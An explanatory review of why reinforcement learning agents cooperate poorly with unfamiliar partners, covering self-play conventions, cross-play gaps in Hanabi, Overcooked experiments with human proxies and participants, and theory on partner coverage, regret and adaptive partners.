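# Why reinforcement learning agents fail with unfamiliar human partners, and how far broader partner training helps

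## How training partners shape what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In many intended uses, the agent has to work with another program or a person. Agents often cooperate well with the partners they trained with but badly with a person who plays differently. A common remedy is to train with a wider range of partners, though researchers disagree about how much that helps.

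At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Its return is the total reward it collects in one episode, such as a game, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action.

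### The partner as part of the environment

With two players in the game, the next state depends on what both of them do. Suppose that the second player follows a policy p that never changes. The learner can then treat this partner as one more moving part of its surroundings, like a lift or a conveyor belt. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the learner takes action a and the partner takes action b. The learner then faces these transition probabilities:

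Tₚ(s′ | s, a) = Σ p(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum runs over the partner's possible actions b. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states the result as a proposition: a fixed partner turns the game into an ordinary single-agent problem, and the optimal policy in that problem is a best response, meaning it earns the highest return with that partner.

Changing the partner changes Tₚ, the transitions the agent experiences, even though the rules of the game, T, stay the same. For example, if the agent leaves an onion on a kitchen counter, one partner may put it in the pot a few steps later, while another may leave it there.

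A small game from Garrido-Merchán's monograph shows how much a training partner can affect what an agent learns. Two players each pick A, B or C and receive the same payoff. Both picking A gives 10, both picking B gives 6 and both picking C gives 4. A mismatch of A with B gives −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. With a partner who always picks A, the best reply is A. With a partner who picks at random, A averages −3.33, B averages −4.67 and C averages 1.33, so the best reply is C. Two learners that both begin by exploring at random therefore tend to settle on C and get 4 instead of 10, because each learned its choice while its partner was still picking at random.

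The proposition assumes that the partner's policy stays fixed. It still holds for a partner with memory if that memory is counted as part of the state, but the agent usually cannot see the memory and has to infer it from the partner's behaviour. If the partner is also learning, the transition probabilities change while the agent is trying to learn them, and the usual guarantees that training will converge no longer apply.

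### The training objective

Researchers often train one agent, the cooperator, with a whole population of partners and then test it with held-out partners, which it has not met. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, write the goal of such training as an average. If S(c, p) is the expected return when cooperator c plays with partner p, and P(p) is the probability of drawing p from the population, training maximises

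J(c) = Σ P(p) × S(c, p)

In self-play, an agent trains only with copies of itself, so the objective reduces to S(c, c). This differs from training with a fixed population in that the partner changes whenever the agent does. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that the two sides adapt to each other. The objective does not reward playing in a way that anyone else could follow.

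An agent can also have a high average return but fail completely with one partner. For example, an agent that earns 200 with nineteen of twenty equally likely partners and zero with the other still averages 190. The average covers only partners in the training population, so the agent's return with anyone else depends on how its network happens to generalise. A policy with memory can at least adjust to its current partner during an episode by observing how that partner behaves.

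### Changed worlds and changed partners

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. It can come from the environment, as when a household robot enters a kitchen with a new floor plan, or from the partner, as when the robot works with a new cook in a familiar kitchen. Zhang and colleagues call the combination "socio-situational shift", and their experiments suggest that practice with one kind of change may not prepare an agent for the other. In a foraging task where two agents had to meet at the same goal, agents trained by self-play across many goal positions coped with new positions but earned lower returns with new partners.

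An unfamiliar partner can make an agent fail in two ways. It may respond differently from the training partners in a state that was common in training, so a plan that relied on their response no longer works. Its actions may also lead the game into states that the agent's network was never trained on.

Human partners add a complication because they learn the agent's habits and adjust their own play to suit. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) points out that an agent with a fixed teammate should learn the teammate's strategy and play the best response, but that even simple games become intricate once the teammate adapts too. Because people adapt, recordings of them playing with each other may not show how they would play with the agent, and their play may change again with each new version of it.

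### Overcooked and models of human players

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built to study coordination in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Zhang and colleagues report that over 700 papers on cooperation with new partners use it. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen, where they repeatedly put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, so a return of 200 means ten soups. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever it is facing. Five kitchen layouts have become standard.

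| Layout | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving around a tight shared space without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Choosing the job that suits one's own side of the kitchen, such as loading onions or delivering soup |
| Coordination Ring | Travelling round a loop between opposite corners without meeting head-on |
| Forced Coordination | A joint plan, because neither cook can serve a dish alone |
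| Counter Circuit | Seeing that the cooks can pass onions across the counter and need not carry them all the way round |

Training takes far more games than volunteers could play. Zhang and colleagues' simulator, for example, ran at around 30,000 frames a second. Researchers therefore often use a model in place of a person. One way to build such a model is behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to train a network on recordings of people's games so that it outputs the action a person took in each situation. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people for each layout, split them into two sets and cloned a model from each. One model served as a training partner, with its choices treated as part of the game's dynamics, as in the formula for Tₚ. The other was the human proxy, a model that stands in for people in tests. They split the recordings so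 that the agent would not be tested with the same model it had trained with.

A human proxy is a rough substitute for a person. Carroll and colleagues' models sometimes got stuck walking into each other repeatedly, until the team added a rule that forced a random action. The models also could not adapt, whereas real participants learned to anticipate the agent's habits during an episode. A good score with a proxy is therefore stronger evidence about partners who play as the recorded people played with one another than about a person who is getting used to a machine.

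### Hanabi and the problem of conventions

The other main test is Hanabi, a card game in which the difficulty lies in communication. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a benchmark because players can see everyone's cards except their own. Two to five players share a deck of 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and try to build one stack per colour in ascending order. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand and uses one of eight information tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit. A perfect game scores 25. Under the published rules a team that loses all its lives scores zero, but many researchers count the cards it had already played, so scores from different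 papers are not always comparable.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to spell out the colour and number of every card it needs. Good players therefore use each hint to convey more than its literal meaning. Even beginners tend to assume that a teammate who gives a hint about a card wants them to play it.

A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners use it. Robots that meet in a corridor can all swerve left or all swerve right, but a robot that swerves left will collide with one that swerves right. This problem does not arise in two-player games like chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because every optimal policy is equally safe whoever the opponent is. In a cooperative game, the value of a policy depends on the teammate's policy. Hu, Lerer and colleagues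 (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found two Hanabi agents that used the same colour hint differently. One gave it to mean "discard your first card", while the other took it to mean "play your second card".

### Self-play, cross-play and the gap between them

Cross-play measures how much agents' conventions hinder their play with new partners, by pairing agents from separate training runs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the same algorithm several times from different random seeds, pair every agent with every other in both seats, and enter the returns in a square table. The average of the diagonal, where each agent plays with its own training partner, is the self-play score, and the average of the other entries is the cross-play score. The self-play/cross-play gap is the self-play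 score minus the cross-play score, and a large gap is a sign that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine at random and score 1 with their training partner. Agents from separate training runs match one time in nine, so they average about 0.11.

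Agents trained by self-play in the cooperative card game Hanabi can score far worse with unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one leading self-play method, and these averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners but 2.52 with each other. The size of this gap depends on the training settings. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) varied the entropy bonus, a term that encourages an agent to keep its choices random during training. With a low bonus, two-player teams scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play, where separately trained agents play together. With a bonus five times as large, they scored 24.48 and 24.45. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

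Closing the gap shows that separate runs of one algorithm agree with each other. Wolski and colleagues found that this agreement can extend across implementations of the same algorithm. In Yokai, agents from different implementations scored 4.85 together, against 4.89 for agents from the same implementation. The agreement may not extend to people, who do not run the algorithm. One self-play agent that Hu and colleagues tested scored 20.99 in cross-play and 9.15 with members of a board game club. The members were not experts, which accounts for some of the drop, but they averaged 15.75 with an agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions.

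### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

In 2010, Stone and colleagues posed the challenge of ad hoc teamwork, which is to build an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates". They proposed comparing agents by repeatedly drawing a team at random from a pool of competent teammates, replacing one member with the agent under test and recording the score. The agent that scores higher overall is the better teammate for that pool, but a different pool might reverse the ranking.

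Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination in 2020 as a narrower problem. Designers who cannot confer about the details each train an agent, and the agents must cooperate at their first meeting, with no time to learn about each other. Each designer may assume that the others had the same aim. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) classes this as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all the players share the same reward. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two problems more sharply. In the lever example, an ad hoc agent trained with a population of self-play agents has learned that partners pull one of the nine levers that pay 1, so it picks among those nine at random. Agents designed for zero-shot coordination all pull the lever that pays 0.9,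 because it is the only one that stands out, and they match every time. More recent work, including that of Zhang and colleagues, uses "zero-shot coordination" loosely for cooperating with any new partner, human or not, without prior training or practice together.

### Coverage of what?

Some remedies aim to stop agents from forming arbitrary conventions. Others train the agent with many different partners, on the reasoning that a stranger will then resemble one it has already met. Du and colleagues call exposure to sufficiently diverse behaviour a core challenge in building agents that can cooperate with new partners. But Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that methods built on partner diversity often do not generalise reliably.

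The lever game shows one limit of training with varied partners. Even when the population includes all nine self-play conventions, the best response to it matches only one time in nine, because the agent gets a single pull and cannot tell which partner it has. In Overcooked, the agent has hundreds of steps to find out, so there is more reason to expect varied training partners to help.

Coverage, the share of what partners may do at test time that training represents, also depends on what one counts. One can count strategies, such as the direction a cook takes round the ring; states, such as a kitchen with onions left all over the counters or a partner standing idle in front of the pot; or the cooperator's best responses to its partners. Fifty policies that all walk clockwise at slightly different speeds may teach the cooperator little more than one of them would, because nearly the same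 response may suit them all. Does widening the partner population make an agent robust to people it has never met, and if so, must it widen the range of strategies, states or best responses?

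## What theory says about covering partner strategies

Self-play has produced programs that beat expert Go players without playing against people in training. Carroll and colleagues used two small game trees to explain why the same approach can fail in cooperative games. In both trees, the agent chooses left or right, and then a human chooses left or right.

One tree is a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses. The agent assumes that the human will make the most damaging reply, so it goes right, where it is guaranteed at least 3. If the human makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the other tree, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because it expects the human to pick the branch worth 8. If the human makes a mistake, both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

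The zero-sum agent is safe because it plays minimax, which means it picks the policy with the best worst-case result across all possible opponents. No opponent can push it below that result, and an opponent's errors can only help it. The guarantee requires true minimax play in every position an opponent can force. Self-play usually only approximates this, and researchers have beaten strong Go programs by steering them into positions they handle badly.

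A cooperator can also choose the policy with the highest worst-case return, but this often guarantees very little. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, neither cook can serve a dish alone. If the partner stands still, the return is zero whatever the cooperator does, so any useful guarantee has to assume something about the partner.

### How small differences between partners add up

A natural assumption is that the new partner closely resembles a training partner. Suppose a cooperator c has trained with partner p and now meets partner q, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Suppose also that in every state, the action probabilities of p and q differ by at most e in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. We can then simulate c's games with p and q side by side so that, while the games are in the same state, p and q choose different actions with probability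 at most e.

The two games stay identical until the partners first choose differently. By step t they have had t chances to do so, so the probability that the games have separated is at most te. Once they have separated, the rewards at a given step can differ by at most 1. Adding up over an episode of H steps gives

|S(c, p) − S(c, q)| ≤ e + 2e + … + He = eH(H + 1)/2

With e = 0.01 and 20 steps, the returns differ by at most 2.1 out of a possible 20. With 400 steps, the length of Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked episodes, the bound is 802, which is uninformative because the highest possible return is 400.

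Using the exact probability that the games have separated by each step lowers the limit on lost reward from 802 to about 303. Some games can lose that much. For example, a team might earn 1 point a step until the partner presses a button that ends all further reward. Over 400 steps, the team earns 400 points with a partner who never presses it, but only about 97 on average with one who presses it with probability 0.01 at each step. Most mistakes in a kitchen do less damage. If each odd action loses the team at most five steps' worth of reward, the expected loss over 400 steps is at most 20 points. How well the cooperator recovers from a surprise can therefore matter more than how closely the new partner resembles an old one.

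In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) prove a bound of the same kind, which also grows with the square of the episode length. They use it to extend a worst-case guarantee to new partners. If every new partner is close to some training partner, an agent with the best possible worst-case score in training will fall below that score with new partners by at most the bound. The agent's average score in training gives no such guarantee, because all the new partners might resemble the hardest training partner.

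Their experiment suggests that the bound can be pessimistic. They trained agents on three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The test partners were 512 random variations on the nine training partners. The maximum score was 15, and the bound allowed a drop of 11.25 points from training to test partners. But the agent trained for worst-case return had the same worst-case return, 3.00, with both groups.

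No practical set of training partners can include one close to every possible partner. Even if a partner has only two actions and ten states, covering every policy it could follow to within 0.01 takes 50 evenly spaced probabilities for each state, or 50¹⁰ (about 10¹⁷) policies in all. If training with a few dozen partners works, it must be because the cooperator's network generalises well or because most differences between partners do not matter.

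### Rare types of partner

The count looks more hopeful if partners fall into a limited number of types and one good example of a type is enough to learn from. Suppose type i makes up a share pᵢ of all partners, and designers draw n training partners independently from the same mix. The draws miss type i with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and a new partner belongs to that type with probability pᵢ. The expected share of new partners whose type never appeared in training is therefore

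U(n) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

If one common type accounts for 50% of partners and ten rare types account for 5% each, 20 draws will almost certainly include the common type. On average, though, they will miss between three and four of the rare types, and about 18% of new partners will be of an unseen type. After 60 draws, that share falls to about 2%.

These numbers depend heavily on how many types make up the rare half. If it contained a hundred types at 0.5% each instead of ten, about 37% of new partners would still be of an unseen type after 60 draws. The formula also assumes that training and test partners come from the same source. In practice, designers often generate training partners by running a learning algorithm repeatedly. If the algorithm never produces a partner who dawdles or changes plan halfway, as a person might, extra runs will not cover the people who do.

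### Average and worst-case training

Even when a rare partner type appears in training, it has little effect on the average return. One alternative is to train for the worst-case return, which is the return with the partner the cooperator handles worst. This can fail if the population includes a partner with whom every policy earns zero, such as a cook who never moves in Forced Coordination. The worst-case return is then zero whatever the policy, so training cannot improve it.

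Training an agent to minimise its largest regret keeps it from focusing on hopeless partners. Regret is the return a best response would have earned with a given partner, minus the return the agent earned. With a hopeless partner, regret is zero because no response would have earned more, so the agent concentrates on partners with whom it could do better.

In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Villin and colleagues' agent trained for worst-case return scored at least 3 points with every training partner, compared with at least 2 for an agent trained for average return. But with one partner, the worst-case agent scored 9 points less than the best response would have. It had trained mostly with a partner who always defects, so it had never learned how to play with one who cooperates. The agent trained to minimise regret, which is this shortfall from the best response, was never more than 3.79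 points short.

They then tried a two-player cooking game similar to Overcooked, with ten training partners and ten new partners produced by the same procedure from a different random seed. The agents in the first three rows below had access to the same training partners but differed in how often they were paired with each one.

| Training aim | Average, training partners | Worst case, training partners | Average, new partners | Worst case, new partners |
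|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst-case return | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 232.0 | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| Best average return | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 |
| Self-play only | 124.8 | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 |

Reweighting the same training partners nearly doubled the worst-case return with new partners, though the reason is not entirely clear. The agent trained for the average did not have the highest average with its training partners, as it should have, so it cannot have finished learning. Some of the benefit of reweighting probably came from spending practice time with the partners the agent had most to learn from. The best agent's worst-case return still fell from 225.3 with its training partners to 66.0 with new ones, although the two groups differed only in their random seed.

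Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, go further by creating new partners during training. Their algorithm alternates between training a partner to maximise the cooperator's regret and training the cooperator to reduce it. Without constraints, this tends to produce partners that sabotage cooperation. They give the example of a robot chef that works well in a narrow kitchen but shuts down for the rest of the episode if its partner comes too close. The best response is to keep a distance, which earns a high return, but a cooperator that gets too close earns nothing more and cannot learn to do better.

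To prevent this, Wang and colleagues also reward the generated partner for the return it could achieve with its own best response, measured from every state reached in training as well as from the start. In the simpler version, which measures this return only from the start, the weight λ on the reward guarantees a minimum return. With λ = 3, the partner's return with its best response must be at least three quarters of the way from the lowest return any partner could produce with the current cooperator to the highest return any pair could achieve.

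Wang and colleagues' agents had the highest average return with held-out partners on five of six tasks. The exception was Overcooked's Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone and an agent trained for worst-case return did best. That method was the weakest baseline on the two tasks where agents most need each other. Wang and colleagues prove that their generated partners are competent, but their evidence that training with competent partners makes the cooperator more robust is experimental.

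The two teams disagree about how to use a worst case. Villin and colleagues had the cooperator practise most with its hardest partners, whereas Wang and colleagues had it practise equally with all the partners generated so far, because some have conventions that clash and the cooperator may be unable to reduce its regret with them. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026), which deals with teams facing an opponent, raises a broader objection to worst-case training, which ignores how likely each type is and so can produce an agent that plays poorly in ordinary conditions.

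### Minimum coverage sets

Many differences between partners do not change the best response. In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) call two partners strategically equivalent if exactly the same policies are best responses to both. In one of their examples, a player chooses A or B while the partner chooses C, D or E. The player scores 1 for choosing A when the partner plays C or E, 1 for choosing B when the partner plays D, and 0 otherwise. A partner can mix C and E in infinitely many proportions, but the best response is always A, so training with more of these partners teaches the player nothing new.

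Lauffer and colleagues computed these groups for small kitchens based on Overcooked. In a short version of Coordination Ring, all the partners they considered belonged to one group, because each cook could watch the other and adjust. In another kitchen, where the cooks had to add a tomato and then an onion at exactly the right moments, there were two groups. When the pot blocked the cooks' view of each other, there were six. The researchers suggest these results help explain why agents can cooperate fairly well with people in Overcooked without training on human data. However, the Coordination Ring analysis used episodes of 11 steps and covered only partners who play optimally from every position, which people don't do.

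*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines the minimum coverage set as the smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. The paper's formal condition is slightly weaker, requiring only that removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. A set can meet that condition without being the smallest possible. If only the best responses matter, the cooperator should train with one partner for each policy in the set.

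Common ways of making a population diverse can miss parts of this set. Several methods train pairs of policies to earn a high return together and a low return with members of other pairs. Rahman and colleagues show how this fails in a game where two agents walk to corners of a grid and receive these payoffs:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
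| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A complete population has one pair for each corner. Its returns within pairs add up to 36, and its returns between pairs add up to 48. In a population with two pairs that go to A and two that go to B, both sums are 40. The duplicated population therefore has higher returns within pairs and lower returns between pairs, so it scores better under these methods however the two goals are weighted. A cooperator trained with it never meets a partner who heads for C or D.

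Rahman and colleagues' algorithm, L-BRDiv, replaces the weighted score with constraints. It trains K pairs, each made up of a partner and the policy meant to be its best response, and maximises the total return within pairs. Each policy must do better with its own partner than any other policy does, by at least a small margin, and better than it does with any other partner. Two copies of the same pair would break these rules, because their policies would do equally well with either partner. Each constraint has a penalty that grows while the population violates the constraint and falls towards zero once the population satisfies it. After the pairs are trained, a separate cooperator trains with the K partners.

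L-BRDiv was the only method to find all four conventions in the corner game. In a foraging game with six possible orders for collecting three objects, it found four or five. Its cooperators earned clearly higher returns with unfamiliar partners in three of four games. In the fourth, where agents received no reward whenever they chose different corners, the older methods also found every convention and did about as well.

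The method had an advantage in these tests because Rahman and colleagues set K to 3, 4, 4 and 6, which matched the number of conventions they had identified in each game. In a new setting, nobody knows that number in advance. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for comparing such methods, includes L-BRDiv to test whether a small, well-chosen population can do as well as a larger one.

### Strategies, states and best responses

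A training population can cover the best responses but miss some of the states the cooperator may face. Suppose one cook always brings onions promptly, while another does the same but sometimes stops in front of the pot. A policy that walks round a blocked pot may be a best response to both, so a coverage set needs only that policy. But a cooperator trained only with the prompt cook never sees a blocked pot, so it may learn a policy that works just as well with that cook but gets stuck behind the other. Lauffer and colleagues' stricter definition would put the two cooks in different groups, because some best responses to the prompt cook fail with the one who stops.

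A partner who acts at random will eventually lead the game into many states, but the best response to random play can be a poor response to a partner with a plan, as in Garrido-Merchán's three-action game.

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, worked out exactly which combinations of states and actions a learner must see to find an equilibrium from a fixed set of recorded games. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. For a single agent, recordings that cover the best policy are enough. With two opposed players, the recordings must also cover every way either player could depart from the equilibrium while the other keeps to it.

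Their proof uses two games with two actions per player. The first player wants a high number and the second a low one.

| | Second player: b₁ | Second player: b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First player: a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First player: a₂ | 0 in one game, 1 in the other | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is a₁ with b₁ if the missing entry is 0, and a₂ with b₂ if it is 1. A learner whose recordings lack that combination cannot tell which game it is playing, however many times it sees the other three.

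The theorem does not apply directly to cooperation. If one designer controls both players in a shared-payoff game, the pair acts as a single agent, and recordings of good joint play can be enough to train it. Such recordings may not be enough when the designer controls only one player. For example, recordings of two skilled cooks who never get in each other's way do not show what to do when a partner blocks the corridor.

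### Coverage without information

As in the lever game, even complete coverage does not help a cooperator that cannot tell which partner it has. Suppose half of all partners follow one convention and half follow another. Matching the partner's convention scores 10, a mismatch scores 0, and a safe action scores 6 whatever the partner does.

| What the cooperator does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Always follows the same convention | 5 |
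| Takes the safe action | 6 |
| Observes the partner first, then matches | 10 |

A cooperator trained with both kinds of partner has learned the best response to each, but if it must act first, the most it can expect is 6. Its regret is then 4 with either partner. No other way of choosing guarantees less, so training will not lower that figure. Wang and colleagues likewise note of their own objective that a policy with zero regret for every partner may not exist.

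If the game instead lasts two rounds and the partner's move is visible, the cooperator can play safe in the first round and match the partner in the second, for a total of 16, compared with 12 for playing safe twice. Over a hundred rounds, the points lost while finding out what the partner does are negligible. Varied training partners should therefore help most in long games where partners reveal their habits early and early mistakes lose few points.

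### Partners who adapt

So far, the partner's convention has stayed fixed while the cooperator learned it. If the partner reacts to the cooperator, trying to learn the convention can make the outcome worse. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) begins with a game in which the cooperator has two actions and the partner has three. The reward is always 1 when the partner plays its third action. Otherwise, it is 2 if the players' actions match and 0 if they don't.

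One partner matches action 1 for as long as the agent plays it, but switches to action 3 for good if the agent ever plays anything else. Another partner does the same with action 2. Even an agent that knows both strategies perfectly must make its opening move without knowing which partner it faces, so it can do no better than choose between actions 1 and 2 at random. This gives an average payoff of 1.5 per round with either partner, out of a possible 2. Loftin and Oliehoek point out that a partner might reasonably act this way, by falling back on a safe routine after an unexpected start.

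Their main theorem concerns partners who always forgive. Whatever has happened so far, if the agent commits to any one action for good, it will eventually receive the same long-run payoff as if it had played that action from the start. Each player picks one of N actions and a match pays 1. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for any learning method there is a forgiving partner with whom it falls short of the best fixed action. The proof sets a different trap for each kind of learner:

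- Some learners eventually settle on one action. The partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. After that it rewards only the action the learner was least likely to choose.
- Others never stop exploring. Each time the learner tries a new action, the partner plays at random for longer than the learner is likely to wait, and would only then begin to match. The learner keeps giving up too early.

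With ten actions, the loss per round can come arbitrarily close to 0.8 for learners that settle and 0.9 for learners that never settle. For learners that might or might not settle, the proof only guarantees a loss of about 0.32.

An agent is unlikely to meet these partners in practice. They know the learner's entire algorithm, the game never ends, and if the learner might either settle or keep exploring, the partner's strategy may be impossible for any computer program to carry out. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every adaptive partner, but it leaves open how well an agent can do with the partners it is likely to meet. A milder version of the problem does arise with ordinary partners. Suppose that a partner always plays the best reply to the agent's average behaviour so far. After 100 rounds of one action, the agent has to play a different one for more than 100 rounds before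 the partner follows. An agent that tests the new action for only 50 rounds will conclude that it does not work.

One approach is to assume that partners are sensible. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, consider partners who do nearly as well as if they had always played the best single action in hindsight, and who also cooperate well with one another. These assumptions do not guarantee that an outsider can cooperate with them at first meeting, because members of such a group may use a handshake, an opening sequence of moves from which each player learns what the other wants. An outsider who gets the handshake wrong may never find out what the partner prefers.

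The outsider can learn the handshake from recordings of the group, but may need a great many. If two players each have six actions and the handshake lasts three rounds, there are 6⁶ = 46,656 possible openings. If all are equally likely, an agent that has seen half of them will fail about half the time.

Loftin and colleagues also show that the agent needs to copy the group's recorded play only until the two players are cooperating well. It can then commit to a strategy that gives a sensible partner no reason to accept less. The number of recordings it needs grows exponentially with the length of this opening phase, but not with the length of the game. Their proof covers repeated games in which every round offers the same choices and payoffs. In Overcooked, by contrast, a clumsy opening also changes the kitchen, for instance by leaving onions on counters the cooks need later.

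## Controlled experiments on why agents fail with unfamiliar partners

Unfamiliar states and clashing conventions can produce the same low score with a new partner. Researchers separate the two causes by changing one part of the training and holding the rest fixed. Their experiments suggest that unfamiliar states cause much of the failure in the original Overcooked kitchens, while clashing conventions cause most of it in Hanabi.

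### The 2019 Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues asked whether an agent trained with a model of people would cooperate better with people than one trained only with other agents. They built six kinds of agent and paired each with the human proxy, the cloned model they had kept out of training.

| Agent | How it learned or chose its actions |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Trained with copies of itself |
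| Population-based training | Trained in a group of three networks, in which altered copies of the best network replaced the worst after each round |
| Human-trained | Began with self-play, then moved gradually to playing only with the cloned partner |
| Imitation | Used the cloned partner itself as the agent |
| Joint planner | Computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step and planned again |
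| Human-aware planner | Planned its own moves around those it predicted for the cloned partner |

The human-trained agent began with self-play because agents that started with a competent clone often let the clone do all the cooking. This problem did not arise in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can earn reward alone, so there the agent trained with the clone from the start.

The proxy cooked less efficiently than the trained agents, so any team that included it would score lower than two self-play agents together. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another agent directly with the proxy and used its return as a "gold standard" for how well a learned agent could do with that partner.

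Self-play and population-based agents earned high returns with their own training partners but struggled to match even the imitation agent when paired with the proxy. The human-trained agent did better than both and came closer to the gold standard.

The planners needed so much computation that the team tested them in only two kitchens. The joint planner did well with itself and much worse with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner that moved as fast as possible. A planner given the proxy's exact policy did better. The human-aware planner, which used the clone to predict the proxy, often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. These loops persisted because both the planner and the human models always chose the same action in a given state, a restriction that kept the computation manageable.

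### The trial with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played all five kitchens with either the self-play, the population-based or the human-trained agent. The human-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clone was a poor model of human play.

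Performance differed between the types of agent by more than chance would likely explain (analysis of variance, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In pairwise comparisons, the human-trained agent beat both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-based agent (p < .01). Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the proxy used in simulation could not do.

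The result depends partly on which games count. The team removed 41 games. Some were broken off or had no human actions, and in many others the participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. With every game included, the effect shrank to F(2,250) = 4.10, which the paper reports as p < .01 but which corresponds to a p of about .02. The advantage over self-play was then no longer significant at the 5% level (p = .06). The main result therefore applies to people who are trying to cooperate, not to all unfamiliar partners.

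One peer reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' paper also noted that the error bars were clearly separated in only two kitchens. Another asked about learning effects, because people always played the kitchens in the same order. All three groups followed that order, so it cannot explain the differences between agents, but it does make it hard to compare one kitchen with another.

### What the failures looked like

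In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, but people used both. When the person was filling the bottom pot, the agent would stand waiting for them to deliver soup from the top one. The human-trained agent used whichever pot suited the situation.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-based agents usually relied on all movement during a given part of the task going in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no such preference, so they and the agents collided repeatedly until the person gave way. The human-trained agent kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to collect soup, but when carrying onions it tended to adapt to the person's route.

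In Cramped Room, agents carrying soup kept trying to move right and then down, even when a person was standing in the top right corner. Going down first would have worked just as well. Some people noticed the agents' habit and learned to keep the corner clear.

Carroll and colleagues describe these observations as speculative. They also measured how well each policy predicted people's actions in the trial. The self-play and population-based policies did poorly, and the cloned models did much better. This fits the idea that self-play agents fail because they expect a partner like themselves, but it does not rule out other causes.

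### Varied states as a rival explanation

The cloned partner acted more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it took the cooperator through more varied states. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that this variety might explain the benefit, whether or not the clone resembled a person. They thought this explanation unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also make agents more robust, but agents trained that way had the same problem. The joint planner also did badly with the proxy, even though it can work out a move from any state.

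Neither reason is strong. Three networks that regularly receive copies of the best one's policy may offer little variety. The planner's failure shows that a wrong expectation about the partner can do harm by itself, but not how much of a learning agent's loss it accounts for. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that training in a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance, but they left that experiment for later work.

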